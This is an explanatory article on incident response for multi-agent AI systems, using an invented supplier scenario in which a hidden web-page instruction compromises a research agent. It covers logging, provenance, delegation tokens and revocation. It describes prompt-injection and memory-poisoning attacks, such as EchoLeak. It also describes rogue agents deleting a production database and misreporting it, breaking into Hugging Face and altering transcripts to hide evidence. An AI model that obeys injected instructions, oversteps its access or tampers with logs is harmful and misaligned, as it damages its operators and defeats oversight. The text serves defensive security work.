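# Incident response for multi-agent AI systems: tracing what other agents did with a compromised agent's outputs

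## Why an incident does not end when the compromised agent is shut off

Incident response is the work an organisation does when its computer security fails: finding out what happened, stopping it, repairing the damage and learning from it. The practice developed around machines, user accounts and malicious software, and groups of cooperating AI agents make it harder. Shutting off a compromised agent is fairly easy, but by then other agents may have read what it wrote, copied it into their own notes and spent money based on it. Their work continues after the first agent has stopped.

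An agent here is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trip, for which a language model alone can write a travel plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from its first input to its last output.

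### How agents pass work to one another

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as one whose agents use tools with delegated authority, share persistent memory, and coordinate by communicating. One agent's output can reach another through each of these features.

The simplest way for a compromised agent's output to reach another agent is through a message, when text written by one becomes part of the other's input. Kong and colleagues describe a protocol for such exchanges, the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), which Google proposed in April 2025. Output can also spread through shared memory, which is any store that several agents read and write, such as a notes file, a message history, a cache, or a vector database (which finds entries by similarity of meaning instead of exact words). Unlike a message, a memory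 entry has no addressee, and an agent may retrieve it days later for a task nobody had thought of when the entry was written.

In delegation, one agent hands another a task, often with some of its own authority. Tools are the path people most easily overlook. They let an agent query a database, send an email or run a program, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed in November 2024, is a common way of connecting agents to them. If one agent uses a tool to change a customer record and another later uses a tool to read it, the customer database has become an unintended channel between the two.

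Little checking happens along these paths. Nguyen and colleagues describe an agent that picks the wrong user ID out of a conversation. The next agent accepts the ID and looks up the wrong person's accounts. A single agent doing both steps might have noticed the mistake, but the second agent lacks the context that would reveal it. A person usually can't see it happen either, because each agent's interface lists only that agent's own tool calls and no single view shows the whole chain. These cases come from a catalogue of threats that a generative model drafted and an expert reviewed, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

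### The supplier example

In this invented example, a company buys components from many suppliers and leaves the routine work to five agents. A research agent reads the suppliers' web pages and reports prices, delivery times and payment details. A planner decides what to order and assigns tasks. A records agent keeps the supplier database, a payment agent pays invoices, and a mail agent writes to suppliers. All five can read from and write to one shared memory.

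On Monday at 09:00 the research agent reads a page containing an attacker's hidden instruction to report a new bank account for one of the suppliers, and follows it. On Tuesday the company's staff notice a problem, and at 15:00 they revoke the agent's access. In those 30 hours the agent produces 60 outputs, of which 40 are messages to the planner and 20 are entries in shared memory.

The 30 hours are the compromise window, which runs from the earliest moment the agent may have been compromised to the moment its access ended. If the staff started the window at the first output that looked wrong, they would be clearing every earlier output only because it looked right. On Tuesday afternoon they do not know which of the 60 outputs contain the false account number, or whether the agent followed only the hidden instruction, so they have to suspect all 60.

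A downstream agent is one that received the compromised agent's output, either directly or through other agents or stored data. The other four agents could all be downstream. The planner certainly is, but whether the payment agent is depends on what the planner told it and what it retrieved from memory.

### How an agent becomes compromised

An agent is compromised when its outputs can no longer be trusted, whatever the reason. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, lists the main risks in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with codes from ASI01 to ASI10. The current edition is labelled 2026 but was published in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The newer Top 10 that OWASP (2026) announced in September is a separate list for applications built on language models in general. Four of the ten agentic risks correspond to ways a single agent can become compromised.

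The research agent was compromised by injected instructions, which OWASP classifies as ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack. Agents are vulnerable to this because they read both data and instructions as text. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an email containing a hidden request. When an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, it instead compiles the earlier emails and attachments and sends them outside the company, without the employee having clicked on anything.

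Poisoned memory (ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning) lasts longer because the hostile text stays in a store and misleads the agent each time the agent retrieves it. Sotiropoulos cites an attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, after which the assistant was still giving wrong answers and following the attacker's lead weeks later. Coding agents have the same weakness. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that Cisco researchers turned a routine developer workflow in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into a persistent injection.

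An outsider who steals an agent's credentials, the keys and tokens that prove what it may do, can act in the agent's name (ASI03, Identity & Privilege Abuse). Credentials also leak between agents. In one scenario from Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for the code-hosting site GitHub, and the token leaks into another agent's context when the assistant hands over a task. An attacker who cannot reach the assistant sends a request to the second agent, which uses the token to make a private repository public.

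Finally, an agent may misbehave with no attacker involved (ASI10, Rogue Agents). The standard example is Replit's coding agent, which made up a maintenance task, deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers about it. A much larger case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

These causes overlap, and the important case for an investigator is when the first agent's output contains more than a false fact. Suppose the research agent copies the hidden instruction word for word into shared memory. Another agent that retrieves the entry may obey it. If it does, it is compromised too, rather than just working from bad information, and it has its own compromise window and outputs to trace.

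OWASP has a separate class, ASI08, Cascading Failures, for what happens after the first compromise. Sotiropoulos defines it as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents, with the harm growing as each agent acts on the previous one's output. In his example, a detection agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, and the defence agents that receive its alert shut down parts of a healthy network. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training page from a security vendor, places a problem confined to one agent or one input under a heading such as poisoned memory, and reserves ASI08 for the spread from there to other agents, sessions or domains. If a responder files the supplier incident only under its cause, ASI01, the label covers only the part that ended on Tuesday at 15:00. The incident also falls under ASI06 for the 20 memory entries and ASI08 for whatever the other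 agents went on to do.

The evidence for these classes is uneven. At its launch, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) linked six of the ten classes to a named real incident or exploit. Cascading failures was not one of the six, and the false-alert story is hypothetical. At the end of 2025, then, how a single agent goes wrong was much better documented than how failures spread from one agent to others.

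### Where the usual phases of response fall short

The standard American guidance on incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2012 revision described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the same work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Organizations feed lessons from all six back into their work as soon as they learn them. NIST made the change because incidents used to be rare and over in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

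Most responders still think of the middle of an incident as a sequence of containment, eradication and recovery. For a rogue agent, this usually means revoking its access, cleaning up after it and restoring service. For each step, the table shows what NIST means by it, what a team might do in the supplier example, and what those actions would leave untouched.

| Step | What NIST means by it | What the team does | What is left |
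|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Preventing the incident from expanding | Revokes the research agent's access | 20 memory entries that any agent can still read; tasks the planner has already handed out |
| Eradication | Mitigating the effects, for instance by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and closing exploited weaknesses | Blocks the poisoned page and replaces the agent's credentials | Copies and summaries of the false account number in other agents' notes |
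| Recovery | Restoring systems to normal operation, for instance from clean backups, and confirming that they work | Starts a fresh research agent | Payments, emails and database changes already made; backups from after Monday 09:00 that contain the false entries |

The first row means that agents can still pick up the bad data after the compromise window closes on Tuesday at 15:00. A run of the payment agent that starts on Thursday may retrieve an entry from Monday, so the incident can still be growing two days after the team has recorded it as contained.

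The guidance covers the supplier case in principle, but responders who look for the signs it describes would miss it. If containment means preventing expansion, a team that leaves 20 poisoned entries in a live store has not contained the incident. Nelson and colleagues also tell responders to look for signs of an incident on other potential targets as well as the known ones, and warn that a superficial search lets an incident continue indefinitely where nobody is looking. But their examples are hosts, services, files and accounts, and responders are told to search these for an "indicator of compromise", a technical trace that an attack has occurred or is under way. A payment agent that has read a false account number shows no such trace, because its software is unchanged, its credentials are valid, and paying invoices is its job.

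*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that many attacks on AI systems involve no malware, stolen credential or network intrusion. At the network level, an attacker manipulating a chatbot looks like any other successful request. The paper draws on consulting practice, not measurement, but the supplier example fits its observation. All 40 messages to the planner were well-formed and came from an agent with permission to send them.

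The usual remedy for damage of unknown extent is to restore everything from before the trouble began. Here that would mean returning the shared memory to its state on Monday morning, which would remove the 20 entries along with 30 hours or more of good work by four other agents, and would not recall a payment. Nelson and colleagues mention the choice between restoring only the affected files and restoring all of them, but a team can choose the first option only if it knows which items the incident affected. They explain that their guidance omits detailed procedures because these now change too often, and differ too much between technologies, to fit in one fixed publication. That leaves the procedures to narrower documents, such as the AI Incident Response Framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group.

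### What to ask about each output

For each of the 60 outputs, the team in the example needs to answer three questions.

1. Did any store keep the output?
2. Which agents received it, and did they pass it on?
3. What did they do because of it?

Answering the second question can send the team back to the first. The 20 memory entries are in a store by definition, but a message can end up in one too, if the system keeps message histories or the planner summarizes the message in its own notes. That summary carries the planner's name and may contain none of the original wording, but it is still tainted. Data is tainted if it comes from the compromised agent or derives from data that does. So if the team learns that the planner received a message and passed on a summary, it has to look for the summary as well.

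Asking who *could* have received the output gives a safe outer limit for the second question, and it is quick if somebody has already mapped the permissions. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend starting with what the compromised session could reach: which documents it could retrieve, which tools it could call, and which downstream systems trusted what it produced. In a group of agents with one shared memory, this may not narrow the search at all, because every agent can reach every other. Three finer distinctions can narrow it.

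A run is exposed if its input included tainted data, and influenced if it would also have acted differently without that data. Investigators can establish exposure by checking the run's input, if it was recorded. They can't establish influence from logs alone, because it depends on what the run would have done with different input. Suppose the payment agent retrieves a tainted entry about one supplier's delivery times while paying a different supplier's invoice, and pays the right amount to the right account. The run was exposed but in all likelihood not influenced. If the agent instead pays the first supplier's invoice into the new account, the run was almost certainly influenced. Other cases are harder to judge, such as a planner that chose supplier A over supplier B after reading six reports, two of them from the compromised agent.

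Tainted data can influence an agent without causing harm. Suppose a payment agent notices two account numbers for the same supplier and holds the invoice for a human to review. The run still counts as influenced because the tainted data changed what the agent did, but the team may only want to tell the supplier why the payment is late.

External actions are a separate category from exposed and influenced runs. They are actions with effects outside the agents' own memory and messages, such as payments, emails and database changes. An influenced run may not take any. For example, the planner might read the false account number on Monday and only write it into a plan for Friday. Nothing has left the system yet, so deleting the plan is enough. An exposed run may take several external actions unrelated to the compromise, as when the mail agent sends its usual order confirmations without using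 the tainted entry in its input.

Distinguishing exposure, influence and external action helps the team avoid two mistakes. If it treats every exposed run as influenced, it will reverse valid payments and withdraw correct emails. These could number in the hundreds, because one frequently used memory entry can appear in the input of many runs. If the team looks only for external actions that are visibly wrong, it will recover the misdirected payment but leave Friday's plan in place.

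On Tuesday afternoon, the responders know of 60 tainted outputs and know that one agent, the planner, received 40 of them. They don't know how many runs were exposed, and whether they can find out depends on what the system was recording on Monday morning, before anyone knew there would be an incident.

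## Records that must exist before the incident

After an incident, the response team may still be able to read the agents' shared memory, but the text each agent had in its input at the time is gone unless a program saved it. Running the agents again does not recover that text, because a model generally gives different outputs even for the same input. For that reason, CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends preserving the raw output along with the system prompt, the user's prompts and the model's settings.

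The harness is the best place to save these records. It is the ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, assembles its input and carries out its tool calls. Normally everything an agent reads or writes passes through it, so it can log all of this without relying on the agent's own account.

### The minimum list

Investigators can answer the three questions with eight records. In the table, question 1 is whether a store kept an output, question 2 is which agents received it and passed it on, and question 3 is what they did because of it.

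| Record | In the supplier example | What the team cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Run 93, one execution of the planner | Separate the planner's runs that read the false account number from those that did not (questions 2 and 3) |
| Parent run | Run 93 started run 104 of the payment agent | Follow an output from the run that received it to the runs that run started (question 2) |
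| Agent identity | The planner, its version and the credentials it used | List the research agent's 60 outputs, where all three questions begin |
| Full input and output | The text of message 17 and the plan written after reading it | See whether a run repeated the false number in other words (question 2), or run the step again without it (question 3) |
| Identifiers of retrieved memory entries | Run 104 read entry 412 | Find the runs that read a given entry (question 2) |
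| Writer and sources of each memory write | The planner wrote entry 412, using message 17 | Recognise a tainted entry that carries another agent's name (question 1) |
| Tool calls with arguments | A payment of €4,200 and the account it went to | Find the payments to the false account (question 3) and the database rows that now contain it (question 1) |
| Each delegation with its scope | The planner lets the payment agent pay this supplier up to €5,000 until Friday | Find tasks still waiting to run (question 2) and the authority behind a payment (question 3) |

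"Full input" means everything the model received, including earlier messages, retrieved entries and tool results. A log with only the user's request and the final answer would omit the entry that misled the payment agent. The team needs the entry identifiers as well as the retrieved text, because the same sentence may appear in several entries with different writers.

Each identifier also needs a version number. Suppose the payment agent reads a false entry, entry 412, on Tuesday, and the records agent corrects it on Wednesday. If the log records only "entry 412", the team will look up the corrected text and wrongly conclude that the payment agent read accurate information.

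If some of these records are missing, the team may still be able to investigate, but it will have more work to check. If nobody logged which entries each run retrieved, the team can treat every run that searched the shared memory after Monday 09:00 as exposed. If nobody logged which agent wrote each entry, the team has to suspect everything that any of the five agents has written since then. Both assumptions are safe, but they may cover most of the company's work for the week.

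### What CoSAI's list covers

Section 3.2 of the CoSAI framework lists twelve attributes to capture from AI systems, six of which correspond to records in the table. `identity` is the user or machine that acted, and `prompt_text` and `completion_text` are the input and output. `retrieved_docs` and `tool_calls` record what the agent looked up and which tools it used. `trace_id/session_id` connects activities across sessions and systems.

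Two of these matches are partial. The definition of `tool_calls` mentions the tools an agent invoked but not their arguments, although CoSAI includes inspection of arguments under a broader category, tool call execution. `retrieved_docs` refers to documents fetched in retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document collection and adds the results to the model's input. A team that reads the definition narrowly would log documents but not memory entries.

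CoSAI's list of twelve attributes has none for a parent run, for the writer or sources of a memory entry, or for a delegation. A team can add these three without departing from the framework, because CoSAI calls the twelve only "some of" the essential attributes.

It should add them, because the attributes on the list can't replace them. A shared trace ID shows that runs 93, 104 and 105 belonged to one job, but not which run started which. Timestamps don't show this either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents did and why, excludes order in time from the relations it accepts, because one step can follow another without depending on it. The missing writer and sources matter most in the supplier example, because without them a search for tainted entries would miss the planner's summary of a false message.

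### How tracing links runs

Distributed tracing, a standard technique in software engineering, records parent runs by following one request through many separate programs. The first program creates a trace ID, and each piece of work done for the request becomes a span, a record with its own ID, its start and end times, and the ID of the span that started it. A program that calls another sends the trace ID and its own span ID with the request, usually in a header defined by Trace Context, a standard from the web standards body W3C. A collector can later assemble the spans into a tree. If the planner calls the payment agent this way, the payment run's span records the planner's span as its parent.

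OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats for such data, and its semantic conventions define the field names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes a span for invoking an agent, with fields for the agent's ID, name and version, the conversation and the data source. Only the operation name and the AI provider name are always required. The agent's ID is required "if applicable", and the chat history is opt-in. No required or recommended field covers the authority that the caller delegated. A system can therefore follow the conventions without recording the text of any input or the scope of any delegation.

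The conventions are also still changing. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post from the vendor TrueFoundry, Boyu Wang (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they still had the status "Development" and no official release. They now cover memory operations, which matter most for question 1. In the discussion of that addition, the contributor nagkumar91 listed the core fields as the store's ID, the record's ID, its content, the query text and the number of search results. The list has no field for the record's writer or source, though the final specification may differ. An investigator might still identify the writer from the span of the run that created the record, if that span survives.

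Where the standard fields are missing or unused, developers invent their own. This happened in the AI project of Drupal, an open-source system for managing websites. The project's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* describes how links between calling and called agents are stored in undocumented tag prefixes and improvised fields. Every dashboard has to decode the prefixes separately, and the developers had already released a new prefix that no existing tool could read. Responders should learn about any such scheme before an incident.

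### Where the link breaks

Tracing works best when one program calls another and waits for the answer. Agents often pass work in other ways.

If a planner agent puts payments in a queue, the payment agent picks them up later with no direct call from the planner. The trace connects the two agents only if the planner's software stores the trace ID and span ID with each queued task and the payment agent's software reads them. Otherwise the payment run starts a new trace and appears to have no parent. A span can have only one parent, so a run that handles ten queued tasks at once can't record all ten as parents. OpenTelemetry's span links can connect a span to any number of others, but developers have to add them.

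**Stored data.** When the payment agent reads Monday's memory entry on Thursday, no call links the two runs, so each has its own trace. The team can connect them only by looking up the entry's identifier in Thursday's retrieval log and then finding out who wrote the entry. The entry itself should therefore include the writer's run ID, so that the ID is still available after Monday's trace has expired. A row in the supplier database likewise needs a history of who changed it and in which run.

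When an agent calls another company's agent, the request header can carry a trace ID, but the spans recorded on the other side belong to the other company. That company may ignore the ID, and even if it records the ID, the first company can't search its logs. The first company can keep the exact request and reply, the identity of the other agent, and any run ID included in the reply. Tracing what the other agent did with the request depends on an agreement, made before the incident, that the other company will keep its logs for a stated time and search them on request.

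Even within one company, a trace stays connected only if every component passes the IDs on. Boyu Wang notes that the conventions for MCP, the protocol for connecting agents to tools, now cover passing Trace Context between client and server, but existing MCP software may not do this. The conversation ID may also be missing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends that logging libraries fill it in when it is readily available. Developers whose application manages its own message history may have to add it themselves.

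### What a provenance record adds

A trace records work, such as which run called another and how long it took. The team also needs to know where data came from, such as which text an entry was drawn from. PROV, published by W3C in 2013, is a general model for recording this. It describes entities (things such as a message or a file), activities (events that use or produce entities) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible for an activity, not only AI agents).

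Suppose the planner reads a message from the research agent on Monday at 10:20 and writes a one-line summary to shared memory. The PROV record of that write has five statements.

| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `wasAttributedTo(message-17, research-agent)` | The research agent wrote message 17 |
| `used(run-93, message-17)` | Run 93 read message 17 |
| `wasAssociatedWith(run-93, planner)` | The planner carried out run 93 |
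| `wasGeneratedBy(entry-412, run-93, Monday 10:20)` | Run 93 created entry 412 on Monday at 10:20 |
| `wasDerivedFrom(entry-412, message-17)` | The content of entry 412 came from message 17 |

From the last statement, the investigator can tell that the planner's summary is tainted even if it shares no words with the message. Together, many such records form a provenance graph, a network of nodes and arrows that shows which data and runs each piece of data came from. The investigator can then search the graph outward from the research agent's 60 outputs.

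The harness can log the first four statements automatically. Derivation is harder to log, because a run that reads six messages may have based its summary on only one of them. It is safer to list all six as sources. This marks some clean entries as tainted, but asking the planner which message it used would be worse. Wang and colleagues divide the links in a provenance graph into instrumented links, which come from the software that runs the agent, inferred links, which come from later analysis, and declared links, which come from the agent's own statements. They consider declared links the weakest, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions.

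For question 3, Wang and colleagues always classify a message's influence on a later action as inferred, because a log alone cannot establish it. That takes something more, such as replaying the step without the message.

They also found PROV too narrow for AI agents in some respects. It has no relation for one text supporting or contradicting another. It also treats an invalidated entity as one that no longer exists, but a responder usually wants to keep a false entry as evidence and mark it unfit for use. Their own scheme of nine relations adds support and contradiction, and redefines invalidation to cover a record that still exists.

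### The survey's checklists for memory and agents

Wang and colleagues also list the fields that future memory and multi-agent systems should expose.

| Event | Fields to record |
|---|---|
| Memory write | Source, time, writer, evidence, confidence, policy context |
| Memory update | Previous version, source of the update and reason for it, conflicts, invalidation marker |
| Memory retrieval | Query, entries returned, ranking scores, context of reuse, who consumed the result |
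| Memory deletion or invalidation | Trigger, invalidating evidence, affected claims and actions, recovery steps |
| Message between agents | Sender, receiver, role, content, cited evidence, delegated task, verification status |
| Multi-agent failure | Responsible agent and step, type of error, message that spread it, what would have happened otherwise |

These checklists fill one of the three gaps in CoSAI's list by including the writer and sources of a memory entry. The survey's text adds the operation that produced the entry, which lets an investigator tell a copied fact from a summary or a guess. The checklists only partly fill the gap for delegations, because they include the delegated task but not the delegated authority. "Permission scope" does appear in the survey's separate list of requirements for trace formats. The checklists have no field for a parent run, so a team has to take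 that from its tracing system.

A team can't use the whole table as a logging specification, because some rows are facts and others are conclusions. Software can record a sender or a ranking score when the event happens, but investigators have to work out afterward which agent was responsible and what would otherwise have happened. A confidence score is also doubtful evidence if the agent supplies it.

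Few existing products collect even the factual fields. In the survey's comparison, memory systems generally supported writing and retrieval but offered limited help in tracing where an entry came from or what it later affected. Security tools that monitor memory from outside did better, but their findings about an entry did not persist beyond the session, and an investigator examining the entry days later needs those findings. The comparison covers a curated set of 71 works, and many of those on monitoring are not yet peer-reviewed, so some products may well do more.

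### Full text, hashes and samples

Complete records are expensive to store and contain a lot of sensitive material. Wang and colleagues mention that agent traces include credentials, confidential documents and private user data.

The team can store less text by keeping a hash of each output instead, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so the team could find exact copies of the research agent's 20 memory entries. But changing one character changes the hash completely, so the planner's summary would not match. The team also couldn't tell from a hash whether an output contained the false account number, or use the hash to run a step again. Hashes don't reliably hide short values either, since a computer can hash every ten-digit account number and look for a match.

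Masking sensitive values before storage can destroy evidence. If the logging software replaces every bank account number with the same row of asterisks, the team can't tell a false number from a true one. A better method replaces each number with a code computed using a secret key, so that the same number always gets the same code. The team can then find every appearance of a false number without storing the account numbers themselves in the log.

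Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of their traces, which saves more space but does more harm. A sample is enough to measure average speed. But if a system keeps one trace in ten at random, and each of the 60 outputs came from a separate trace, the team can expect to have about six of them. The chance of having both the Monday run that wrote an entry and the Thursday run that read it is one in a hundred. Smarter sampling doesn't solve this if it happens at the start of a span. When software creates an agent, OpenTelemetry marks the operation, provider, model, and server address and port as useful for sampling, but none of these fields can be used to predict which runs the team will need to trace on Tuesday.

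A workable compromise is to keep the run IDs, parent links, entry IDs, writers, sources and delegations for every run, because they take little space. The full text goes into a separate encrypted store with tighter access and a shorter retention period.

### How long to keep them

Privacy law restricts long retention. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as their purpose requires, and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have it erased. The identifiers may count as personal data if they lead back to a person. CoSAI advises setting retention objectives when designing the system. Boyu Wang points out that OpenTelemetry, the logging standard, defines the form of the data but leaves the retention period, the legal basis and the access rules to the operator. He suggests deciding, before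 turning on text capture, which environments may record full text, what to filter, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it.

An organisation should keep text for at least as long as it might need to notice a compromise and investigate it. It should keep records of a memory entry's writer and sources for as long as any agent can read the entry, and then until the investigation period for its last reader has passed, rather than for a fixed number of days. If logs expire after 30 days but entries stay in memory for a year, agents will spend most of that year reading entries whose origin nobody can establish.

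### Keeping the log out of the agents' reach

A compromised agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of what it did. Investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had to deal with altered transcripts. If the log is stored in shared memory, other agents can also read and change it.

The harness should send each record to a separate service, using credentials that no agent holds. The service should accept new records but refuse to change or delete old ones until their retention period ends. An agent that can run programs may still take actions that the harness doesn't record. For example, the harness might log one command while the program started by that command sends fifty requests. The team can check the harness's records against independent logs kept by the database, the web server and the payment provider, which CoSAI also recommends preserving.

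Separate storage protects the log from the agents but not from the people who run the log service. A hash chain helps because each record includes the hash of the one before it, so changing or removing an old record breaks every later link. If the company regularly deposits the latest hash with an outside party, nobody inside can rebuild the chain undetected. Wang and colleagues found no mention of such protection in the descriptions of the monitoring systems they reviewed. An unprotected log is tolerable for debugging, where the people reading it also produced it, but weak when an insurer or a regulator has to rely on it.

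Tamper protection can conflict with erasure, because removing a customer's text would break a chain built from full records. The company can avoid this by chaining the identifiers, their order and a keyed hash of each text. It can then delete the text and still show that nobody removed or reordered the records around it, though nobody can check what the deleted text said. A chain also can't show that a record was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded everything.

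Even an intact log needs careful handling, because it contains the attacker's hidden instruction word for word. If the team asks an AI assistant to summarise Monday's records, the assistant may follow that instruction. CoSAI warns that AI-based forensic tools can themselves be attacked and suggests running them in an isolated environment.

A log doesn't show what the system failed to record, so teams need something to compare it with if they are to find the gaps before an incident. Wang and colleagues say there is no agreed measure of how complete a trace is, and suggest comparing it with a test run whose every step is known. A small version would suit the supplier company. In a test copy of the system, one engineer has the research agent report a harmless made-up fact, and notes every place it goes as the other agents summarise, store and act on it over several days. A colleague who knows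 only the original message then tries to find all those places from the logs.

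## What revocation stops and what it leaves running

When the supplier company's staff revoke the research agent's access on Tuesday at 15:00, they disable its main credential at the identity provider, the service that issues and checks credentials. The agent can't log in again, but much of what it obtained or started before 15:00 can continue to work without a new login.

| What can continue | In the supplier example | What ends it |
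|---|---|---|
| Access tokens the agent already holds | A one-hour token for the shared memory, from 14:40 | Expiry at 15:40, or a memory service that checks each token with the issuer |
| Tokens it passed on | A token it gave a helper agent to read price lists | Revoking that token as well |
| Sub-agents it started | The helper itself, still reading pages | Stopping the helper and revoking its own credentials |
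| Queued and scheduled tasks | A price check that runs every night at 02:00 | Holding the queue and disabling the schedule |
| Cached sessions | An open login to a supplier's web portal | Closing the session at the portal |
| Shared accounts | A second portal login that the mail agent also uses | Giving the mail agent a new login and closing the old one |

An access token is a piece of data that a service accepts as permission. Many services check only its signature and expiry time, so they keep accepting it until it expires, even after the issuer revokes it.

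Even if the team deals with every row, the payment agent can still pay the false account. The planner gave it permission to pay this supplier up to €5,000 until Friday, and the research agent supplied only the account number. Revocation removes authority that one agent passed to another, but it doesn't stop an agent with valid authority from acting on tainted data.

### How a token records delegation

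Many access tokens follow OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access to a service. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, define how a program trades one token for another. Suppose a purchasing manager has authorised the planner to pay invoices, and the planner delegates one payment. The payment agent sends the issuer a subject token, which represents the manager, and an actor token, which represents itself. The issuer can reply with a narrower token that names everyone involved:

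```json
{
  "sub": "purchasing-manager",
  "scope": "pay-supplier-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planner" }
  }
}
```

The first `sub` is the person whose authority the token represents. The outer `act` names the agent now using it, and the inner `act` names the agent before that. The research agent isn't listed because it sent the planner a message but gave it no authority. A responder who searches for tokens with the research agent in their history may find the helper's token but will not find this one.

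The chain is also optional. If the request contains only a subject token, the new token can name the manager alone, and the payment service can't distinguish the agent from the manager. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, reports that agents often impersonate users this way.

A delegation chain, where one exists, is more useful for tracing what happened than for blocking access. RFC 8693 requires a service to base its decision on the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only, so the service won't refuse a token just because a compromised agent appears in its history. Revoking the planner's token may also leave the payment agent's token working, because exchanging one token for another doesn't tightly link the two. RFC 8693 lets each implementation decide whether revoking one also revokes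 the other.

Two draft standards address the gaps in the record. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check a delegation path through successive exchanges. RFC 8693 has no common rules for doing this. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors in different types of token. Until such rules are in use, investigators may find the whole chain in one system's tokens and only the last agent in another's.

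### Why offline tokens are hard to revoke

With token exchange, every delegation goes through the issuer, which takes time but gives the company one place to refuse a delegation. Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that let the holder make a narrower token without contacting the issuer.

The issuer of a Macaroon computes a signature s₀ = HMAC(K, id), where K is a secret key and id identifies the token. HMAC combines a key and a text into a short code from which the key can't be recovered. To add a restriction c₁, such as "only supplier 17", the holder computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and passes on id, c₁ and s₁. A service that knows K can repeat the calculation to check the token. The recipient can add further restrictions but can't remove c₁, because that requires s₀. Biscuits also let holders add restrictions that recipients can't remove, but they use public-key signatures, so a service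 can check them without holding a secret.

The issuer takes no part in this narrowing, so it has no list of the resulting tokens. A service could refuse every token containing the original id, but that would cut off every agent further down the chain, including those doing legitimate work. The service would also have to check an up-to-date list, which requires a network call that the format was meant to avoid. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revocation as extremely hard or even impossible when the receiver validates everything offline.

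To limit the damage, that proposal suggests short-lived tokens that agents have to renew about every five minutes. If each agent in a chain can issue a fresh five-minute token just before its own expires, a token three levels down can outlast the revocation by almost 15 minutes. Capping each token's expiry at its parent's prevents this. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another method, heartbeat-bound credentials, in which sub-agents' credentials lapse unless the parent keeps proving that it is running, so stopping the parent ends them within a known time. South prefers limits on the number of uses, because a fast agent can do a great deal in five minutes.

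The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets an identity provider send security events to other services in near real time, so they can be notified of a revocation before the token expires. A related protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, can instruct a service to end a particular account's session, which would close the open portal login in the example. Both work only if the receiving service takes part and acts on the messages it receives. Neither can recall a task from a queue, and a service that validates offline tokens without listening for signals won't be notified of the revocation. South still calls revocation in these systems largely unsolved.

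### What CoSAI asks for

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) uses "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations, a distinction that matters most for revocation.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Treat each agent as an identity distinct from users and ordinary service accounts | Give each running instance its own identity |
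| Delegation | Keep delegation chains visible in credentials and logs; never let a delegation exceed the delegator's effective permissions | Name both agent and principal in the token; narrow the permissions at each step; limit the chain's length |
| Revocation | On decommissioning an agent, revoke its identity, its tokens and the rights it delegated | When revoking any delegation, invalidate all those that depend on it; use delegation tokens that last seconds to minutes; have services listen for revocation events |
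| Records | Log the creation, change and retirement of identities in a store nobody can alter | Log each significant action with its agent, principal, permissions and decision |

An organisation must revoke delegated rights when it retires an agent, but cascading revocation at other times is only a recommendation. It can therefore meet the requirements without being able to cut a delegation chain during an incident. Responders should find out before an incident whether their system can do this.

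The paper also gives conflicting advice on shared accounts. Its first phase of adoption includes eliminating them, but "Crew", one of its three patterns for creating identities, has collaborating agents share a service account. If the supplier company had set up its five agents as a crew, revoking the research agent's identity would have stopped all five. Separate identities can prevent this. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes an experiment in which several attacking agents and one legitimate agent used a gateway containing bait credentials. Each agent had its own signed identity, and revoking the agents that took the bait left the others connected.

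### Work that finishes after a stop order

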